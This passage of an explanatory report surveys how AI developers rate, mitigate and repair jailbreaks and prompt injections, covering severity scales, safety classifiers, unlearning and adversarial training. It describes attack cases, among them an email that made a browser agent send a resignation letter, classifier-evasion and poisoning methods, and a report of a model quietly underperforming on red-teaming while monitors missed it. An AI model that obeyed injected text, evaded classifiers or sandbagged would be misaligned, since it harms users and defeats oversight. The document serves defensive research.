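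Scorers may raise the provisional level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software; no mitigation is likely soon; or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other unfixed flaws. The second reason is unusual for a severity score, but it suits AI models because a developer may have no quick way to remove the behaviour.

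Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used logging software. In two hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In a third, a present-day model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0.

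A CJS level therefore needs a date. The rule against lowering a score seems to apply only within one assessment, because in the Log4Shell examples a later assessment is lower. The discoverability score can also rise over time. A jailbreak scores 0 on that axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and gets the full score once someone posts it online. A developer who receives a private report should therefore plan for the rating the jailbreak would have if it leaked.

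### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, a bug bounty programme that pays researchers for reports of model flaws, uses a formula instead of levels. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. 0DIN caps the count at 5 vendors and 31 models. RT, or retargetability, is the share of prohibited subjects on which the jailbreak works. 0DIN sets it to 0 if the technique can't be adapted to other subjects. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the harmful output.

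Two invented cases show how the formula behaves. The first jailbreak works on only one model from one vendor, but there it works perfectly on every subject. With fidelity averaged over successful outputs, its score is

10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 6.5

The second works on every model from every vendor, but only makes them recite the opening of *Harry Potter*, which is one of 0DIN's test subjects because the text is under copyright. Its score is

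10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) = 7.0

The recital gets the higher score, even if the first jailbreak affects the most capable model in the world. On the CJS scale, the recital would rate at most CJS-0 because it gives a hacker nothing, while the first jailbreak could rate as critical.

The formula suits 0DIN's purpose better than these cases suggest. A bounty programme needs a consistent way to rank techniques that may affect many companies. The formula's inputs are mostly counts, so two people should get similar answers. It also screens out trivial reports by requiring a technique to work on at least one model that isn't from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, whose models 0DIN considers too prone to breaking their own rules. For a single developer deciding whether a report needs an immediate response, what the jailbreak lets people do matters much more than how many rival models it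 affects.

The number of known jailbreaks is also a poor guide to severity. 0DIN already had 11 that worked on Fable 5 when a different one made headlines. The safeguards were therefore imperfect, but 11 minor jailbreaks could be less serious than one that enables expert-level attacks.

### Objections to the new scales

Resilient Cyber objects that companies would own the scale used to rate their models, and compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability scores. The rule that scores may only rise gives only limited protection, because capability gain is a matter of judgement and a developer who sets it to zero ends the process at CJS-0. An outside body that checked a sample of ratings would give more protection.

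The newsletter Resilient Cyber recommends moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS, now at version 0.8, covers data poisoning and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and so has a stake in the recommendation. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so a move to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

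Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible when a developer is deciding what to fix first, because blocking something that any scanner can do protects nobody. But those tools include other companies' models, so the baseline moves as new models are released. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model are rated less severe, even though attackers are better off than before. Each developer could then correctly say that its own jailbreaks add little, and none would have a high-rated flaw to fix.

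The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak that produces help with a biological weapon has no CJS level, although it might be a developer's most urgent report of the year. 0DIN's tests include chemical and biological subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven scoring modules, which also cover illicit drugs and genetic manipulation. However, 0DIN scores these answers largely by checking for expected ingredients and conditions. This measures how much prohibited content a model produced, not how much it would help someone who already has a textbook.

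### Measuring the cost of an attack

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, estimates the cost of developing a jailbreak that works reliably, rather than rating individual jailbreaks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components, built a toolkit that recombined these automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

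Developing an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok 4.5 for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

A price is easier to interpret than a sum of four judgements, and an outsider can measure it without the developer's cooperation. Researchers could also check whether a repair worked by using the same toolkit to compare the price before and after. But the price measures how hard a model is to break, not what an attacker gains by breaking it, so a developer would still need something like capability gain to rank its reports.

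The figures are also probably too high for a skilled attacker. They assume someone who runs the toolkit with little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models. The researchers also withheld some attacks. And $14,000 is the cost of finding a jailbreak, so if the person who finds it posts it online, others can use it without paying that cost.

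## Reducing the harm without retraining the model

A developer that has confirmed a serious flaw can rarely wait for a new version of the model. It can usually act sooner by changing who can use the model, what instructions the model receives, and which requests and answers get through. The table lists the main options, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times come from documented cases where they exist and are otherwise estimates.

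| Measure | What it takes | Time | Cost to users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature or model | Control of the servers | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses it | Downloaded copies keep running |
| Roll back | A sound earlier version | About a day | They lose the update's improvements | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Limit access | A way to check who users are | Hours if the checks exist, otherwise weeks | Legitimate users are shut out | Attackers obtain approved accounts |
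| Change the standing instructions | Someone to edit and test a text | Hours | Some harmless answers get worse | The model follows the attacker's text instead |
| Add or retrain a safety classifier | Examples of the attack, training data and processors | 16 hours to several weeks | More false positives | New variants get through |
| Change the surrounding code | Engineers who know the application | Days to months | Features may break | The patch misses a route |

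The order isn't strict: OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it started the rollback.

### Switching off, rolling back and limiting access

Switching off a hosted model takes almost no engineering and stops every attack on it, including those nobody has reported. In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A developer can quickly restrict access for only some users if it has already built the checks to identify them.

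A developer can also block questions on a single subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system sends blocked requests to a less capable model, so users still get an answer. The company says waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

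Rollback suits flaws that an update introduced, such as GPT-4o's flattery. It requires the developer to have kept the old version and to have enough hardware to run it for all users.

Restricting access preserves the capability for people the developer trusts. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic first released it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Its Life Sciences Verification Program also gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards. This avoids blocking many of their legitimate requests, but someone has to vet the applicants, and anyone who steals an approved account gets the same permissions.

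### Changing the standing instructions

An engineer can add a warning to the system prompt in minutes, but the model may still follow the attacker's text instead.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, compared this measure with other quick defences. They observed that researchers keep breaking supposedly robust defences, sometimes within hours of release, and proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block whole families of them from a few examples.

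To test the idea, the researchers built a benchmark from six known jailbreak strategies. The defender sees a small number of successful attacks from each strategy and adapts. The researchers then try new attacks of the same form and a variant of each strategy that the defender has not seen. They also count refusals of harmless requests, using WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT.

In the instruction-based defence, a language model wrote a short text to add to each user's prompt and revised it until the known attacks stopped working. This worked better than retraining a classifier when both had only the original examples. But adding generated variants of the attacks barely improved the instruction-based defence, and the classifier then performed better.

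Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules. Rules written from one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold. They did considerably worse on the modified variants, as expected, because they match wording.

### Retraining a safety classifier

The best defence in the experiment was a retrained classifier that screened requests before they reached the model. The procedure has five steps:

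1. Staff collect examples of the attack from reports or monitoring.
2. A language model generates variants. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per strategy, each imitating the style of an example but asking for something different.
3. Engineers fine-tune the classifier on the variants together with harmless requests.
4. They choose the blocking threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request. Peng and colleagues set it to keep the refusal rate where it had been before.
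5. They test the new classifier and deploy it, leaving the main model unchanged.

Retraining the classifier on one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of attacks of the same form by 99.6%, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. It cut the success rate of unseen variants by 93.6%. About 1 in 250 of the familiar attacks that would previously have worked still did, compared with about 1 in 16 of the variants. The figure for variants is more relevant to real use, but it may still be optimistic because the researchers fixed the variants in advance and did not tailor them to the retrained classifier.

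Generating variants accounted for much of the improvement. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% when the classifier had only the original examples and about 1.3% when it had the full set of variants. False positives rose slightly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to WildChat, which supplied harmless requests for both training and testing.

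The method assumes that the developer will notice successful attacks, at least afterwards, and that they will do little damage in the meantime. Peng and colleagues say it may be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm. If a jailbreak reveals the design of a weapon, for example, the answer that prompts the retraining may already have done that harm.

### Classifier repair in a commercial product

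*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many hours each step takes in a working product. Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, sells a safety classifier with 1.7 billion weights. Since April 2026 the company has updated it mainly through a pipeline of AI agents.

Staff spend about 2 hours confirming a new threat and gathering at least 30 examples. Language models take about 5 hours to write some 4,000 training requests and another 3 to check and select them. Retraining on eight high-end processors takes about 6 hours, for a total of 16. Two of the six updates described in the paper needed a further 8 hours of corrective training. Staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat.

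About half of the generated requests are harmless. If the threat is a new style of jailbreak, most of these harmless requests are ordinary questions rewritten in that style, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style itself. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, they are legitimate questions about gambling. The agents then keep all the requests that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones. When the researchers dropped all the easy ones, the retrained classifier did clearly worse.

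The agents decide whether to deploy a new version by its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false positives in one number out of 100. The version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the agents generate fresh data, and if it fails again, a person takes over. Every version starts from the same base model instead of building on the last version, so staff can discard a bad update completely.

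The pipeline closed 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language that the generating models wrote poorly. Staff working by hand had closed three or four threats a month.

These hours cover only part of the patch latency. The count starts when staff take up a threat, which may be long after someone first encountered it, and apparently excludes the review before release. Ming and colleagues say that this review and the rate at which threats surface now determine how quickly threats are patched. Sangfor's classifier handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it could miss an attack that develops over a long conversation.

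Some researchers have tried to remove the human confirmation at the start. For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll road operator that runs a customer service chatbot. They found that an existing classifier blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests when they were encoded. Their own classifier treats requests that differ from its training data as possible jailbreaks and trains on them automatically. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two training steps, and kept an F1 score of about 85 on ordinary requests.

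A harmful request doesn't have to look unusual, though. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it never flagged them, and so never learned to block them. AdaptiveGuard is a rival to their own system, but the limitation follows from AdaptiveGuard's design.

Automatic retraining also gives attackers a new target. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that doctored attack reports can corrupt a classifier retrained on them, so that it blocks harmless requests or misses real attacks. They note that Anthropic uses the Rapid Response method in its own safeguards. Sangfor keeps its human check partly to make such tampering harder, which seems well worth the 2 hours of staff time.

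### Choosing the blocking threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. The margin also gives some protection against minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to harmless requests.

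Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks a day. The classifier gives harmless requests an average score of 0 and attacks an average score of 4, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier blocks every request that scores above a threshold t, it blocks a share 1 − Φ(t) of the harmless requests and misses a share Φ(t − 4) of the attacks, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising t therefore blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more attacks.

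| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 233 | 309 | – |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 159 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 6,210 | 67 | 53 |
| 2.0 | 22,750 | 23 | 375 |

Each widening of the margin adds more blocked harmless requests than the one before. Going from 2.5 to 2.0 catches 44 more attacks but also blocks about 16,500 more harmless requests. That could be reasonable if the attackers want help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify if they only want the model to swear.

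Retraining the classifier can reduce both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests. If it raises the average attack score from 4 to 5, a threshold of 3.5 misses 67 attacks instead of 309 and still blocks only 233 harmless requests. In Sangfor's results, retraining raised the share of harmful gambling requests caught from 43% to 99% and cut the share of harmless ones blocked from 18% to 1.5%. The original classifier already caught 97% of role-play jailbreaks, but it also blocked 67% of harmless role-play. The retrained classifier blocked under 2% and missed no more attacks than before.

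Fable 5's biology classifier started with a very wide margin, which Anthropic later narrowed. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what to allow and block, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The update came on 7 August 2026, about two months after the model's launch, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no rate. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so the model still can't be used for professional biology research.

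This took far longer than Sangfor's 16 hours, but Sangfor was adding a known attack to a classifier's training. Anthropic was redrawing the boundary between permitted and forbidden biology, which requires people to agree. Quick retraining can also make a classifier flag more harmless requests, as happened with coding requests after Anthropic retrained a classifier in June to stop a reported bypass.

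### Cheaper and stronger classifiers

Anthropic's original classifier design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. A language model writes training examples for the classifiers from these rules, so engineers can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating more examples.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests. A more usable version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic, this version needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak.

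Further testing showed that attackers could get the model to disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. This worked because the system judged questions and answers separately, so more examples might not have fixed it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question.

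That design was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first stage that needs little compute. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the full classifier.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

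| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large. The final version adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a large model.

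The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. The size of the reduction in false positives depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. But its newer build of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about 32%.

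These systems can all be broken. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the contest used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) then reported a fully automated attack that got past Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, and recommended monitoring patterns across many requests. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they say the repeated blocked requests would probably have got an ordinary account banned. Suspending accounts can therefore make up for some of a classifier's mistakes.

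A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one disguising technique and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the large gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

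### Changing the code around the model

Many prompt injections, like the one in the MathGPT case, do harm only when another program acts on the model's output, so engineers can restrict that program instead of changing the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard such repairs are.

A review of 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components found 41 vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through the actions of a language model. In almost half of these, the application ran code or expressions that the model had written. The review compared the 41 with 75 other flaws in software built around language models, such as a web interface that lets users write files where they shouldn't.

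The correct patches for the 41 model-dependent vulnerabilities changed a median of 43 lines, versus 14 for the comparison group. Patches in both groups typically changed a single file. The additional lines were at the point where the model's output enters the rest of the program. That point needs checks that ordinary software doesn't have.

Ma and colleagues then asked five AI repair agents, each running on four models, to write the patches. A patch counted as correct only if the software still built, every test attack failed and all normal functions worked. The agents repaired 25.8% of the model-dependent vulnerabilities on average, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the comparison group.

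Results varied widely between models. Agents using GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, repaired only 7 to 14% of the model-dependent vulnerabilities. The best combination tested, an agent called OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% of them and 56% of the comparison group, so the extra difficulty nearly disappeared. Newer models are likely to do better still.

Failed patches often met only one of the two requirements. Depending on the agent, 27 to 44% of failures kept the software working but left the vulnerability open, while 11 to 25% fixed the vulnerability but broke something useful.

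In one case, an attacker could create files through the database queries that a model wrote using the LlamaIndex library. An agent tried to prevent this by blocking queries that contained certain words, including "attach", which also blocked legitimate queries about a column with that name. The library's developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action, regardless of the query's wording.

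In another case, a chat program displayed web code from the model without cleaning it. An agent's patch cleaned messages on their normal route through the program, but some messages bypassed that route. The developers instead cleaned the code at the point of display, which every message has to pass. In both cases, the better patch was applied where the model's output takes effect.

### EchoLeak from report to fix

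EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how long this kind of repair can take. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and promptly reported it to Microsoft, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft first tried a stopgap, blocking the pathways between applications that the attack used, but this failed.

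Microsoft reserved a CVE identifier on 9 April, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). It attempted a fix that month, but in May its engineers found further security problems around the same vulnerability, which delayed the complete fix. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft resolved the flaw on its servers in May. The company published the CVE record on 11 June, and Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete.

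The vulnerability database GCVE's copy of Microsoft's record tags Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. Customers therefore had nothing to install, and the adoption stage took almost no time.

The repair took between 90 and 150 days; only the months of the report and the fix are known. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that it took five months, which he considered unusually long. The repair time was close to the usual time for ordinary software in the Zero Day Initiative's data. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Better preparation could shorten that stage without any advance in AI.

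On 4 June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another vulnerability in M365 Copilot that could let an attacker obtain information over a network. Its record, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has the same title as EchoLeak's. The two flaws may have different causes. But patches to the code around the model close particular routes by which data can leave, and the model may still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

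## Repairing the model by changing its weights

A model that follows instructions hidden in an email will keep doing so until someone changes its weights, however many routes engineers close around it. Developers have five main ways to change them:

| Method | What the developer needs | Time and cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The original training data, minus the harmful part | Weeks to months on a full training cluster (about $4.6 million for GPT-3) | The new model has jailbreaks of its own |
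| Fine-tuning on corrected examples | Prompts that exposed the flaw, with good answers | Hours to days | Reworded prompts still work |
| Editing selected weights | One association to change, and its location in the model | Minutes | Related questions still get the old answer |
| Unlearning | Examples of what to remove and what to keep | Hours to days | Further training brings the knowledge back |
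| Adversarial training | People or models that keep finding new attacks | Up to the scale of a model's main reinforcement learning run | Attacks that nobody found still work |

The figures for GPT-3 and for adversarial training are published, and the other times are rough estimates.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

The most thorough option is to remove the harmful material from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on data without text about biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments). That was over ten times better than existing methods that developers apply after training. But the models could still use the information when someone put it in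 the prompt.

Filtering suits dangerous knowledge, which comes from particular documents. It does much less for prompt injection, because a model obeys an email out of a general ability to follow instructions, which makes it useful and which no particular document taught it. Filtering is also laborious. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* calls it "challenging, at best", since modern models train on nearly the entire internet.

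Fine-tuning is much cheaper than retraining the model from scratch. Staff collect prompts that exposed the flaw, write or select a good answer to each, and train the model on these pairs along with ordinary examples, so that it keeps its other skills.

Fine-tuning can fail because the training examples don't determine what the model learns from them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned to separate instructions from other text could learn a shortcut based on where the text appeared. Such a model passes tests that put the text in the usual place but fails when an attacker moves it.

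### Editing selected weights

Developers would prefer to change only the weights responsible for a flaw. Researchers can do something like this for single facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues described the best-known method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

The method treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers k, which might represent "the Eiffel Tower", and multiplies it by a grid of weights W. The result, Wk, is another list of numbers, which later layers turn into "Paris". Suppose an engineer wants the input k\* to produce a different output v\*, which later layers will turn into "Rome". The simplest edit is

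W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

Here W′ is the edited grid, v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the desired output and the current one, and k\*ᵀ is k\* written as a row instead of a column. The product k\*ᵀk\* is the sum of the squares of the entries of k\*. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*.

Mathematicians call the change "rank-one" because it is the product of a single column and a single row. In a 4,096-by-4,096 grid, it can alter all 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers are enough to specify it.

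The edit also affects other inputs. An input k receives a fraction k\*ᵀk / k\*ᵀk\* of the correction. If k\* is (1, 0) and another input is (0.6, 0.8), the second input gets 60% of a correction meant only for the first. Meng and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing k\*ᵀ with (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ in both the numerator and the denominator, where C is a matrix that records how the layer's inputs usually vary together. This steers the edit away from patterns that many inputs share.

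Even a successful edit is narrow. A model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not mention the tower when someone asks for landmarks in Rome, because it stores the association in each direction separately. The method is even less suited to jailbreaks, which have no single k\* to edit because many differently worded requests can produce the same behaviour.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without repeating the training. A common approach is to look for weights θ that minimise

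R(θ) − λF(θ)

where R is the model's average error on material it should keep, F is its average error on material it should forget, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign means that training rewards mistakes on the unwanted material. Developers might use this to remove a private person's address or knowledge about weapons.

However, a model can make mistakes on a subject without having lost the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that were supposed to be gone, then asked about other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which they could not have done if the knowledge had been gone.

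*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that unlearned knowledge can return even without more training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods that also protect their general usefulness retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% after they were quantized to four bits per weight. This is probably because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes.

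These results matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune or compress it. Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't do either, so unlearning may be an adequate mitigation there. But a model that has stopped repeating someone's address may still contain it, so it would be a mistake to tell that person the address has been removed.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it. The developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

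min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over a in A of L(f_θ(a(x)), y) ]

In this formula:

- x is an ordinary task, and y is the behaviour the developer wants on it.
- E is the average over all such pairs of tasks and behaviours.
- A is the set of changes an attacker is able to make, and a(x) is the task after one of them.
- f_θ is the model with weights θ.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's behaviour gets further from y.

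The inner part finds the most damaging attack on each task, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the harm from that attack.

Researchers first used this method on image classifiers, where A might contain every change too small for a person to notice. A computer can search such a set fairly well by nudging each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. For a chatbot, A contains practically every text an attacker could write, so nobody can find the true maximum, and developers use the best attacks they have instead.

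This substitution is the method's main weakness. The loss from the worst known attack is never higher than the loss from the worst possible one, so a low training loss shows only that the model resists attacks the developer can find. *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), says that earlier collections of attacks were too small, so models quickly adapted to the specific patterns in them and stayed vulnerable to attackers who changed tactics.

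### How OpenAI retrained its browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company found and repaired a flaw in it.

First, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attacker model drafts a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would have produced after reading it. The attacker model then revises the instruction and retries, several times if necessary. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's full reasoning.

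One attack it found was a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked. It deployed the new weights for all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, after some of the attacks exposed gaps in monitoring and in the agent's standing instructions.

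OpenAI doesn't give the dates on which it found the attack, started the training or shipped the weights, so readers can't calculate the patch latency. It also doesn't give the attack's success rates before and after the update.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI published much more detail about a stronger attacker, GPT-Red. It is a red-teamer, meaning that it attacks systems on the developer's behalf to find their flaws. GPT-Red started with the weights of GPT-5.5 and learned by playing against a group of defender models. Each round had these steps:

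1. The training program selects a defender and a task, such as searching the web or editing code.
2. It selects a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if a real attacker couldn't have carried it out. GPT-Red earns nothing for these.
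5. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must complete the task because otherwise it could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. Using a variety of defenders also helped, since in preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a separate, smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that learned during training with attackers whose weights stayed fixed. Defenders trained against the learning attackers became robust faster and were more robust at the end.

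The safety training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, making it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI does not disclose the price. Few other developers could afford it, although a smaller company could presumably run the same procedure on a smaller model.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that in a repeat of a 2025 contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human contestants. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut prices to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

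OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. The results depend on how closely each test resembles the training:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Relation to its training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's injections typed directly into a chat | Same type of attack, in new settings | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | A known class of attack | Under 10% succeeded, down from over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
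| GPT-Red attacking the contest scenarios | New scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the contest | Written by people in 2025 | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets and a type of task kept out of training | Deliberately different or harder | The model resisted between 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

The last row is the most informative. OpenAI sorted one set of attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also left out all agentic coding tasks, in which a model uses files and tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 became more resistant to these unfamiliar attacks during training, although some still worked up to half the time. Its true resistance may be somewhat higher, because errors in the automatic scoring sometimes make a score of 100% impossible.

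The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive, because people wrote those attacks for older models and had no opportunity to adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red isn't a full substitute for human attackers. It is poor at attacks that develop over a conversation, which people manage easily, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that it does not find.

An automated attacker might also hold back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, underperformed on safety research and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If an attacker that held back supplied the training data, the defender would look robust only because it had faced weak attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack, which probably reduces the risk, but comparing its results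 with those of human testers would be a sensible check.

### Whether training only closes the listed cases

Critics of adversarial training often say that it teaches a model only a list of known attacks. Jasmine Cui, who co-wrote *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, made this argument to MIT Technology Review in July 2026 (*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*). She compared such training to Bart Simpson writing lines on the blackboard, which never stops him from misbehaving in some other way. Her co-author Charles Ye said there is "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable".

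Their argument concerns how a model identifies the source of the text it reads. A chatbot receives one continuous stream of text, in which hidden tags mark each part as the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or outside material such as a web page. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each part has. A model that had only memorised known attacks would fail on new ones, but one that tracked the tags reliably could ignore any command in a web page, however an attacker worded it.

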